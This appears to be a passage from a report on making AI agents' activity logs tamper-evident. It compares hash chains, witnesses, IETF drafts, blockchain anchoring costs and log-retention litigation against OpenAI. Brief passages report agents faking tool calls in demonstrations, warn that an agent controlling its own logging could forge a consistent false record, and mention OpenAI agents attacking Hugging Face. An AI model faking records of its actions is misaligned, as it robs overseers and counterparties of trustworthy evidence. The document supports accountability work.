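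RFC 3161, the timestamp standard from 2001, is simpler and weaker, because the timestamping authority does not check whether one hash extends another. The reader must also trust the authority's clock and key.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) addresses a different threat, an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log. In their design, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can derive all the others. An intruder who takes over at entry 6 gets the current key but cannot reverse the hash to get the key for entry 5, so the first five entries are safe from forgery. The intruder can write anything from entry 6 onwards, and Schneier and Kelsey accepted that no security measure can protect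 entries written after an attacker has gained control.

The limit is more severe when the suspect is the operator, because firm A controls the machine from the first entry and could keep a copy of the first key. A witness doesn't remove the limit either, because if firm A's software recorded a false approval, the witness would help preserve it.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach assumed from the start that the log-keeper was untrustworthy. Their history tree is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive and supports both kinds of proof described above. They estimated that proving the presence of one event among 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their prototype did it with 3 kilobytes. They stressed that outsiders have to ask for the proofs, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody audits the log.

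Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google specified in 2013, applies these ideas to website certificates. A certificate tells a browser which public key belongs to a domain name, and the companies that issue certificates, called certificate authorities, sometimes issue false ones by mistake or after a break-in. The system works as follows:

1. A certificate authority submits a new certificate to several public logs, which other organisations may run.
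2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, commonly 24 hours.
3. The log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and publishes a signed statement of the tree's size, its root and the time.
4. Browsers check that a certificate comes with the promises they require.
5. Monitors download the new entries and look for suspicious certificates, while auditors request proofs that the log has kept its promises and has only grown.

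In September 2015 the logs helped reveal that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google could detect the certificate because the entries were public and it knew which certificates it had requested. Agent logs mostly lack this advantage. Firm A's log, for example, is private, so its witness compares hashes, and no outsider reads the entries until a dispute begins.

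Certificate Transparency has also shown that hashes alone cannot establish the cause of a mismatch. In 2021 a flipped bit corrupted an entry in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, so the published root no longer matched the entries. Outsiders noticed, and DigiCert had to replace the log. The fault was apparently an accident, but tampering with the entry would have produced much the same mismatch. Gossip, in which browsers and auditors compare the roots they have seen, has also proved difficult, and an IETF draft describing it expired without becoming a standard.

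### What the 2026 proposals require

Several proposals now apply these methods to agents. Most are Internet-Drafts at the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual Internet-Draft is not a standard. Anyone can post one, the IETF does not endorse it, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), for example, is intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for its first version lists no publication stream for it.

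*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file that packages a session's log with a program for checking it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for conversations from different vendors' agents. Sharif revised *Agent Audit Trail* on 19 August, Birkholz and colleagues their draft on 31 August, and Stone *AIVS* on 4 September.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a general architecture for registering signed statements in a public or shared log. It has more standing than Halo-record because an IETF working group adopted it. Halo-record is free software with an open format, which Kuan controls.

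| Proposal | What it records | What is signed, and by whom | Is an outside party required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Audit Trail*, version 01 | Twelve required fields, including agent, time, action, outcome and previous hash; inputs and outputs only as hashes | Each record, optionally, by the agent or a separate recorder | No; Sharif recommends storing the session's final hash elsewhere |
| *AIVS*, version 01 | Session, action, tool, inputs, outputs, cost, errors and time | A hash of the session, optionally, by whoever holds the bundle's key | No, by design |
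| *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, version 01 | Model and provider, messages, tool inputs and results, reasoning where available, system events | The whole record, optionally, by whoever produces it | No; a signed record can carry receipts from an outside log |
| SCITT | Any content, with the issuer and subject named | The issuer signs the statement; the log service signs a receipt | Yes, a service that runs the log |
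| Halo-record | Tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals; inputs as hashes and redacted summaries | Nothing in the basic chain, which uses no key | No; the witness is optional |

In AIVS, the hash of each entry covers seven fields: the entry's number, the session, the type of action, the tool, the cost, the time and the previous hash. Stone leaves out inputs, outputs and error messages so that operators can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain. This is a serious weakness, because the manager's answer in entry 4 would normally be an output. Either firm could change it from yes to no in its own copy, and every hash and signature would still match. Sharif avoids this by putting a hash of each tool's inputs and results inside the chained record.

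The omission also undermines Stone's claim that storing an agent's JavaScript in full, next to a hash of the code, gives cryptographic proof of exactly what ran. Both the code and its hash are in the inputs, which the chain does not protect, so anyone could replace the two together. Firm A could also supply a checking program that always reports success, so a recipient who distrusts firm A should use the separate copy that Stone publishes. Stone does warn that an agent in control of its own logging could build a false but consistent chain from the start.

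Stone wants recipients to be able to check a file without contacting any server or authority. This goal is sensible and compatible with using a witness. The witness can sign the log's root and entry count, and firm A can include that signature in the file. Firm B can then check the signature offline if it already has and trusts the witness's public key.

Sharif's revision covers the timing of log entries in more detail. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, it requires an entry before any action that moves money or changes outside data, and a second entry should follow the action. Each entry has a field for whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. But Firm A fills in that field, so the log alone cannot prove that it is accurate. An RFC 3161 timestamp on the first entry would help, but Sharif only recommends such timestamps, and only for agents with the strongest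 identity checks. The revision still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027 at the earliest.

For agents whose identity an authority has certified, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a network gateway, write the log, because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This reasoning is fair as a defence against the agent, but if firm A runs the gateway, firm A's incentives still apply. The draft also recommends that a separate recorder sign with its own key, but inconsistently tells readers to check signatures with the agent's key.

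Birkholz and colleagues keep the most readable content, including full prompts and tool results. In the February version of their draft, the signer applies one signature to the whole record when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. They acknowledge that nobody can detect a change made before signing, and that the signer could later claim the key was stolen or dispute the time of signing. To settle such arguments, they recommend independent evidence from a service such as SCITT's, and their August revision keeps a signing method that works with those services.

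Under SCITT, firm A would sign its session record, or a hash of it, and submit the signed statement to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to a tamper-evident log, and returns a receipt that proves the statement is in the log. SCITT doesn't specify what an agent's record should contain. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes rules for records in independent custody, because operators can alter logs they control. That draft expires on 15 October unless Emirdag renews it. AGTP-LOG, another individual draft at the IETF, has the platform that runs the log sign each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own history, but it leaves the role of witnesses to a later version.

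*Agent Audit Trail* and AIVS both record each session in a separate chain, whose first entry has no previous hash. Firm A could therefore also discard an embarrassing session, or run the same task twice and present the better record, without breaking any chain. A witness would not notice if firm A sent it hashes only for the sessions it wanted to keep. AIVS lets operators link each file to the one before it but does not require this. A single numbered log for all sessions, with regular reports to a witness, would make it much harder to drop a session later.

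There is no sign yet of agreement on one format. The IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) names at least five other drafts with overlapping aims and acknowledges that chaining, signing and offline checking are not new. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting to discuss a charter for agent auditing work, lists the draft by Birkholz and colleagues as one possible solution. W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, which Stone co-chairs, uses an earlier version of AIVS as a starting point for discussion. W3C community groups are open to anyone and do not produce official web standards.

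### Agreeing on a witness

The main objection to witnesses is that the parties have to agree on one beforehand. Firm A can choose a witness on its own, but firm B has little reason to accept it if firm B has never heard of it or suspects that firm A owns it. Once a dispute begins, it is too late to choose another, because a hash submitted then proves only what the log contained at that point. Halo-record's documentation similarly states that a witness run by a vendor itself proves nothing to the vendor's customers about completeness.

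Payment creates a milder problem. The customers of a paid service like the one Kuan plans would presumably be the vendors it watches, which is the same conflict of interest that auditors have. A witness can do less than an auditor to favor its client because it doesn't judge the log's contents, but it could still backdate a hash or discard one that the client doesn't want kept.

Supporters can reply that firm A should use several independent witnesses. Suppose there are five, and firm B accepts a root only if four have signed it. Two conflicting roots would then need eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does this, because it asks for a consistency proof before signing each new root. In general, if there are n witnesses and firm B requires q signatures, equivocation needs at least 2q − n dishonest witnesses. A higher q gives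 more protection, but it also means that fewer offline witnesses can stop the system. In this example, two are enough.

In Haber and Stornetta's second scheme, the document's hash determines which members of a large group must sign it, so an author cannot easily choose accomplices as witnesses. Collecting many signatures also seems practical. Syta and colleagues, in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2016), had more than 8,000 witnesses jointly sign a statement in under two seconds.

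Using several witnesses makes agreement easier because firm B does not have to trust any one of them completely, though it still has to accept the list of witnesses. In Certificate Transparency, browser makers publish lists of the logs they accept, and certificate authorities have to comply. Nobody has that kind of power over agents yet, though insurers or large customers might acquire it. Until then, two firms whose agents deal with each other for the first time may well have no witness in common. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain for this situation.

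## The view that the fingerprint belongs on a public blockchain

Firms A and B can both read a public blockchain such as Ethereum without having discussed it first, so firm B does not have to trust a witness that firm A picked. If firm A published a fingerprint of its log there on the day of the order, firm B could check the log against it years later, and so could a court or an insurer that had no contact with either company at the time.

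Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a public blockchain only when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party, for example when one organisation's agent hands a task to another's and the result causes harm. They accept that a timestamping service or a transparency log (a public append-only log like those used by Certificate Transparency) may be cheaper and simpler when two companies have already agreed on an auditor.

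Companies that sell blockchain timestamps argue for using them more widely. Hepp founded OriginStamp, one such company. His *Tamper-Proof AI Agent Logs* (2026) recommends sending a hash to Bitcoin and Ethereum every hour for most company agents, and immediately for a large payment or a medical decision.

### How the Agent Flight Recorder works

To test the idea, Bindschaedler and colleagues built the Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code that sits between an agent and its tools. It writes one event with eight fields for each tool call. The event for firm A's chair order would hold the proposed order, the result of the spending-limit check and the version of the rule, the manager's identity and the exact question the manager saw, the order as sent, and firm B's reply. It would also hold a hash of the catalogue data the agent had read, and the software versions. If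 firm A's agent had delegated the purchase to an agent at firm B, firm B's event would contain the hash of firm A's request, so an investigator could trace the request from one log to the other.

This design keeps the approval next to the order it covers. But the recorder can finish the event only after firm B has replied, so the event cannot prove that the approval existed before the order went out. To prove that, firm A would have to record the approval as a separate event, which the design allows.

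The recorder splits each event into a payload and a record. The payload holds the eight fields, and firm A encrypts it and stores it privately. The record is a short label with the event's number, the time, the tool's name, a hash of the payload and a hash of the record before it. The remaining steps use only the records:

1. The recorder links the records into a hash chain as the agent works.
2. After a set number of events, 100 in the main tests, it closes the batch, which the researchers call an epoch, and computes the Merkle root of the epoch's records.
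3. It combines this root with the result from the previous epoch to get a 32-byte hash called the epoch root.
4. It sends the epoch root to a smart contract, a small program that runs on the blockchain.

If Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, the epoch root is:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The first epoch has no predecessor, so the recorder uses 32 zero bytes in place of Rₜ₋₁. Every epoch root depends on all the earlier ones, so if firm A removed a whole epoch, the next epoch root would no longer match.

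The contract stores the epoch root, a hash of the previous epoch root, the epoch number, the account that sent the root, and the time of the block. The log's contents stay private, but an epoch closes after a fixed number of events, so a competitor that knew firm A's account could use the time between anchors to estimate how busy firm A's agents were.

To check the order, firm B needs the event's payload, its record, the decryption key, and about seven hashes from the Merkle tree. It then does the following:

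1. It decrypts the payload, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash in the record.
2. It hashes the record and combines it with the other hashes to get Mₜ.
3. It reads the previous epoch root from the blockchain, computes Rₜ, and compares it with the published value.
4. It checks that each anchor refers correctly to the one before it.

Once firm B has these materials, it needs no more help from firm A. Without the key, firm B can still do the last three steps and confirm that firm A committed to this record, but it can't tell what the payload contains.

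### Disclosing one event at a time

An auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand should not be able to read the other 997. The Flight Recorder therefore encrypts each payload with a different key. It derives these keys in two stages from one master secret, using HKDF, a standard method that nobody can practically reverse:

Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, epoch ID), and kᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event ID).

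Firm A gives firm B only kᵢ, the key for the chair order. Firm B cannot compute the epoch key Kₜ from kᵢ, so it cannot open firm A's orders from other suppliers. Firm B can still see from the numbered records that later events exist, and it can ask firm A to open them if it suspects that the manager withdrew the approval.

The scheme protects much less when a court compels disclosure. Anyone who obtains Kₜ can derive the key for every event in that epoch, and anyone who obtains the master secret can open the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme offers selective disclosure only when the audit is cooperative. Shorter epochs would limit how many events each epoch key opens. If each event had an independent random key, no key could be derived from another, but a court could still order firm A to hand over all of them.

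The researchers suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work. Such a proof could show that a purchase complied with the spending rule without revealing the purchase, so some requests for evidence might not require any decryption.

### What the tampering tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, which they attacked at ten positions, including the last two events. They edited, deleted and reordered events, and also created a second version of the log that split off from the original. The table gives the share of the ten positions at which their verifier detected each attack. Each column after the first adds a layer to the one before.

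| Attack | Plain or structured log | Hash chain | Merkle tree for each epoch | Blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught those changes because the last epoch's root also covers the final event.

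The 100% detection rates without an anchor apply only if the attacker changes events but not the stored hashes. Firm A can recompute the Merkle trees and epoch roots as easily as a hash chain, and the verifier will then find nothing wrong. The table's last row comes close to testing this, since the second version also had correctly computed hashes and passed every check that did not use an anchor. So in a dispute with the operator, the detection rate without an outside copy of a hash is effectively zero for all four attacks. The researchers partly concede this by stating that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

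With an anchor, detection follows almost automatically, because a different set of records gives a different root. The test therefore confirms that the software works, but it doesn't measure how much real tampering the system would catch. The 10,000 events also divided evenly into epochs of 100, so even the last event was in a closed epoch. Firm A's eight entries would not fill an epoch, so they could be rewritten until later sessions filled it, unless the recorder also closed an epoch at the end of each session.

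Any outside party that held the epoch roots would have caught the second version too. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test signed digest files, timestamping services or any other alternative to the blockchain, and leave that comparison to future work. As they report, anchoring was the only tested configuration that allowed neutral verification, but the other four had no outside commitment of any kind. The case for a blockchain over its alternatives therefore rests on their argument about trust, which the experiment did not test.

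The performance results are more informative. With every layer switched on, the recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes. Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The overhead was therefore roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, which is negligible next to a database query or a web request. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close an epoch and sign a blockchain transaction, but it could do that work in the background.

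As a check, the researchers replayed five real sessions of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, with 38 events in total. The full recorder took about 14 microseconds longer per event than plain logging. None of the events was an approval or a delegation, so the fields that matter most in a dispute between organisations have been tested only synthetically.

### What anchoring costs

Anyone who writes to Ethereum pays a fee in ether, its currency. Each operation uses a certain amount of gas, a unit of computing work. The price of a unit of gas is usually given in gwei, or billionths of an ether.

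Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a layer-2 chain. Layer-2 chains process transactions separately and settle them in batches on Ethereum's main chain, which makes each transaction cheaper. An anchor used 91,800 gas on average. A log of 100,000 events in epochs of 100 needs 1,000 anchors, so at the researchers' assumed main-chain prices of 30 gwei and $2,500 per ether, the total is:

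1,000 × 91,800 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 = $6,885

For a layer-2 chain, they assumed a gas price of 0.01 gwei, which gives $2.30. They measured the amount of gas used but not its price, because ether on a test network has no value. Base also charges for publishing transaction data on the main chain, which the calculation does not list separately.

The main-chain figure is now far too high. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide on Ethereum's official site, tells developers not to assume 10 to 30 gwei and gives an April average of about 0.5 gwei. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) reports a median of 0.062 gwei on 26 November. Prices still vary, and CoinGape's *Ethereum Geth Developer Proposes Storage Changes as Glamsterdam Gas Costs Raise Concerns* gives a range of 0.08 to 8.3 gwei. The table applies these prices to the same 1,000 anchors.

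| Prices used | Gas price | Ether price | Cost for 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-2 chain, researchers' assumption | 0.01 gwei | $2,500 | $2.30 |
| Main chain, researchers' assumption | 30 gwei | $2,500 | $6,885 |
| Main chain, April 2026 average | 0.5 gwei | $2,350 | $108 |
| Main chain, 26 November 2026 | 0.062 gwei | $1,692 | $10 |
| Main chain, top of the range reported in November | 8.3 gwei | $1,695 | $1,290 |

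These lower fees weaken the argument for layer-2 chains. Many of these chains depend on a single computer, called a sequencer, to accept and order transactions. If the sequencer fails or rejects an anchor, the operator can force it through the main chain, but the log is unprotected in the meantime. A company that chose a blockchain to avoid relying on one party might reasonably pay $10 to use the main chain.

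Cheaper anchors also let an operator use shorter epochs. At one event per second, an epoch of 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of events that an intruder could rewrite before the next anchor. Epochs of ten events cut that to ten seconds but raise the cost tenfold, to about $23 on the assumed layer-2 chain or $96 on the main chain at the November price.

Each anchor will probably need more gas after Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, which raises the charge for permanently storing new data. CoinGape's *Ethereum Retains Glamsterdam Gas Fee Changes, Sets December 15 for Final Test* reports that developers confirmed the higher charges on 26 November and expect to activate the upgrade in January. Writing to a new storage slot now uses 22,100 gas. Documentation on docs.rs puts the new charge at 97,920 gas, or 1,530 for each of 64 bytes.

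Each Flight Recorder anchor appears to fill three new slots, judging by its measured gas. If so, an anchor would use roughly 320,000 gas after the upgrade, and the November bill would rise from $10 to about $33. An operator could avoid most of the increase by putting the epoch root in a transaction without storing it in a contract, though readers would then have to search the chain's history for it.

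### Sharing one transaction through OpenTimestamps

Operators that need only an occasional timestamp can get one free from OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016. It lets any number of users share one Bitcoin transaction. A user's software hashes a file and sends the hash to a public server. The server combines all the hashes that arrive within a second into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a calendar server, whose operator promises to commit it to Bitcoin and keep the proof available.

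The user receives a provisional proof in about a second and can download the complete one a few hours later. The complete proof lists every hashing step from the file to the Bitcoin block, so the user no longer needs the calendar server. The software uses two calendar servers by default because a dishonest one could fail to deliver a proof, though it could not forge one.

According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, the calendar servers are free and require no registration. Todd used OpenTimestamps to timestamp 750 million files, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*.

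Bitcoin timestamps are slow and imprecise. Todd estimates that a block's stated time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough for the dispute over the chairs, which began three weeks after the order, but not to show that the manager approved the order ten minutes before it went out. For similar reasons, *snaproot* (2026), which describes a system for proving that files have not changed, rules out Bitcoin for registering a photograph at the moment someone takes it. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a timestamp authority can be more precise still if the reader trusts its clock.

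OpenTimestamps also keeps no list of which hashes belong to which log, so it cannot show that firm A has only one version, and a trusted timestamp has the same limit. Todd gives the example of a colleague who denies what he said in a chat a year earlier. A timestamped chat log is decent evidence against him only if nobody could have known at the time which sentence would matter, since someone who did know could have timestamped two conflicting logs. A person at firm A is unlikely to have prepared a false refusal for forty chairs, but software could easily prepare both versions of every approval. OpenTimestamps is therefore weak protection against an operator that planned to cheat from the start.

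### What an anchor proves about the approval

Suppose firm A anchored the manager's approval on the day of the order, and firm B's check succeeds. Brömme, who is more careful on this point than most advocates, explains that this shows the exact bytes of the record existed no later than the anchor and have not changed since. His design takes selected events, puts them in a fixed format, hashes them, anchors the hashes, and issues certificates that an auditor can later verify. It is a general plan with no performance or security tests.

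The anchor does not show who wrote the approval. The blockchain identifies the account that sent the epoch root, but that account belongs to firm A's recorder, not the manager. Even a signature from the manager's own key would not prove that the manager had authority to approve the purchase. Brömme suggests requiring several key holders to sign before the system anchors anything, but warns that one compromised system might hold all their keys.

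The approval could also be false. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had managed to fake tool calls in a few demonstrations. Anchoring one of those fake calls would only have preserved it. A hash chain commits to what the recorder wrote, so Hepp goes too far when he describes it as "a cryptographic commitment to what did happen".

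The order of anchors on a blockchain is weak evidence of which event caused which. When several agents send anchors at about the same time, their order on the chain may depend on network delays or on who paid the higher fee. Brömme recommends a separate component that numbers events and links each one to the event it responds to. This would help an investigator reconstruct the purchase, but if firm A runs the component, the links are only firm A's own account of how the events were connected.

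An anchor also sets only the latest date on which a record could have been written. It stops firm A from inventing an approval today and dating it three weeks ago, but it does not stop anyone from recording an event late. This matters for legal deadlines such as the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which gives manufacturers 24 hours from becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability to send an early warning. Brömme thinks anchored records could help to verify when a manufacturer detected a problem. But a manufacturer that learned of a vulnerability on Monday could write and anchor its detection record on Wednesday. The anchor would be valid, and only some other record from Monday would expose the delay.

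The EU AI Act's logging duty does not prescribe blockchains or any other cryptographic protection, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out. Hepp says his architecture "directly satisfies the traceability mandate" of the Act. Brömme more cautiously describes anchoring as a source of evidence that cannot itself establish compliance.

### What the parties still have to arrange

Bindschaedler and colleagues state in their comparison of methods that a blockchain requires no prior agreement. Firms A and B don't need to agree on where A publishes its hashes, but they still need to agree on some other matters, and doing so before the order is much safer than doing so after it.

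As with a witness, firm B has to know which identity, here a contract and an account, belongs to firm A's log. The researchers suggest that operators publish these details in a signed statement. Once firm B knows them, the blockchain protects well against equivocation. If firm A anchors two different roots for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

The parties also need to make sure that someone keeps the log. If firm A loses the payload or refuses to produce it, the anchor proves only that a log existed. Firm A's refusal might count against it in court, but firm B would still lack the evidence. Firm A could give an encrypted copy of the payload to firm B or to a storage company at the time of the order. Firm A would still control the key, so the contract should state when it must disclose the key.

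Timing is harder to police. Firm A decides when to anchor, and therefore how long it can still rewrite its latest entries. A long delay is visible afterwards because each anchor carries the time of its block, but the delay may be innocent. Fees might have risen, the layer-2 chain might have been down, or the agent might have been too idle to fill an epoch. Anchoring at fixed times, even when there are no new events, would rule out an idle agent as the explanation.

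Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an outsider monitor how regularly the anchors appear. This brings back a kind of witness, but one that is easier to agree on, because the anchors are public and anyone can monitor them. It is harder to find someone willing to do it. The researchers would prefer to solve this by having the operator deposit money that a third party can claim by proving fraud. They have not built this, and it would reward proof that two anchors conflict more readily than proof that an anchor was late for a bad reason.

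Over the long term, anchors depend on the chain surviving and its cryptography staying secure. *Ether Kurs* (2026) reports that ether fell to $1,526 on 3 December amid fears that quantum computers could break current encryption. Such computers would threaten digital signatures more than hashes. An attacker who could forge firm A's signature might publish new anchors from its account, but still couldn't find a different log that matched an old hash. In case a chain dies, *snaproot* lets users combine their old hashes and anchor them again on another chain, but this works only while the first chain is still reliable.

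### When a blockchain adds something

The alternatives differ in whom a reader must trust and in whether they reveal a second version of the log. The table draws on the comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues but lists OpenTimestamps separately from a contract like the Flight Recorder's.

| Method | Whom or what the reader trusts | What the reader must accept or know | Does it reveal a second version? | Cost to the operator |
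|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digests | The signer | The signer's public key | Only if readers compare their copies | Negligible |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and key | The authority | No | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or its witnesses | The log, and firm A's identity in it | Yes, if someone checks the log | Low |
| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network | Bitcoin | No | Free |
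| Contract on a public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | The blockchain, and firm A's contract and account | Yes, for that contract and account | About $0.01 to $1.30 per anchor on Ethereum in November 2026 |

A signed digest is enough when the signer has no stake in the dispute, as when AWS signs the digests and the dispute is between firms A and B. A timestamp authority works for an operator that wants to prove when a document existed, if its readers already accept the authority. Neither would help firm B much if it suspected firm A of keeping two logs.

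Even then, firms A and B may not need a blockchain. If the order message included a signed hash of firm A's log, firm B would already be the witness. A blockchain would add an independent date and a copy that neither firm could lose, a small improvement for most orders of office chairs.

A transparency log is a closer alternative to a blockchain, since anyone can read a public log without prior arrangement, as they can a public blockchain. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a system called Sello in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and submits it to such a log. The service can do this in the background, so the agent does not have to wait. The paper does not measure how long the submission takes, because that depends on the log's operator.

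Bindschaedler and colleagues would object that a log requires firm B to accept its operator. Firm B must also accept the blockchain, so the difference is one of degree. Ethereum has far more independent participants than a typical log has witnesses, and firm A could not plausibly control them. Most of the blockchain's advantage would disappear if a log with many independent witnesses became as widely accepted for agents as Certificate Transparency is for websites. Bindschaedler and colleagues list a shared transparency log for agents from different vendors among their future directions. Such a log could also anchor its root on a blockchain, so that its users would not each need a contract and ether.

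For now, a blockchain is most useful to people who did not expect to need the log. Hugging Face was not doing business with the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026, so it received no message that could have included a hash and had no reason to agree on a witness. If OpenAI had been anchoring its session records under a publicly announced account, Hugging Face could have checked any disclosed records against anchors made before the dispute.

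## The view that records should be few, short-lived and optional

Hugging Face could check OpenAI's records against an anchor only if OpenAI had kept them, but privacy is an argument for keeping less. A session record can hold anything the agent read or received, such as a customer's medical details, an unreleased price list, or a password an employee pasted into a prompt. Some of the people it describes never used the agent and don't know the record exists.

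Even the log of the chair purchase contains the names of an employee and a manager and the details of a payment. A year of such logs would show how long each manager took to answer and how often they refused. Firm A could use this information to find managers who approve everything without reading it, which is a good reason to keep records of approvals, but the firm could also use the same information to rank its staff. A thief who copied the logs would get all of this information at once, and a court could order firm A to hand it over.

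Few people defend every part of this view. Brömme warns that anchoring every message to a blockchain adds cost, noise and privacy exposure, but he would still keep routine messages in the company's own storage. OpenAI, which stood to gain if evidence against it no longer existed, has argued in court for short retention and for letting users delete their chats.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

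The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They claim, among other things, that OpenAI's models can reproduce their articles word for word. Users' conversations might show how often this happens. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

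According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and customers who used OpenAI's programming interface (API) on ordinary terms. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt, as were API customers with zero-retention agreements. The software developer Willison pointed out that the order applied to temporary chats, which users expected to disappear. It also applied to companies that had built agents on the API, so OpenAI had to keep these companies' data for a lawsuit in which they had no part.

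OpenAI held the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People also delete chats about their health or their employer, and nobody can tell which chats are suspicious without reading them.

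OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving data from accounts linked to dozens of web domains the publishers listed, many of them small news sites.

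OpenAI said in October 2025 that the remaining data dated from April to September. The range probably starts before the order because chats that users had deleted in April had not yet been permanently erased in May.

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that users had not deleted. According to Lee (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, they first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

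OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. It also claimed that 99.99% of the transcripts were irrelevant. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, Wang rejected that description. The publishers had argued that they needed the logs to test OpenAI's defences as well as to find copied articles. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, partly because users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to OpenAI.

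The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore contains none of the deleted chats kept under the preservation order. Chats still in a user's history could be sampled, unless the user had deleted them in time. The sample is better evidence for short retention than the preservation order, which led to no reported disclosure of a deleted chat.

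A confidentiality order protects the sample, but Anderson Kill is unsure how well OpenAI removed identifying details. Agent sessions would be harder to anonymize than chats, because file paths, email addresses and account numbers can appear in any tool call or result.

The publishers have since asked for more logs, and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

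OpenAI opposed the request on 14 August and denied violating a preservation order. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the requested penalties could stop it from relying on the 20 million conversations in its own defence. So the order to produce them stands, and the current dispute is over who may use them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of it without a trial.

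Courts sometimes refuse requests for logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that Judge Wang denied OpenAI and Microsoft access to the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool that the Times uses, because she found them neither relevant nor proportionate to the needs of the case.

An operator that wants to keep fewer records has to decide this before it expects to be sued. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit. Firm A can routinely delete its logs after 90 days, but once it expects firm B to sue, it has to stop deleting those relevant to the suit.

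### Zero-retention terms

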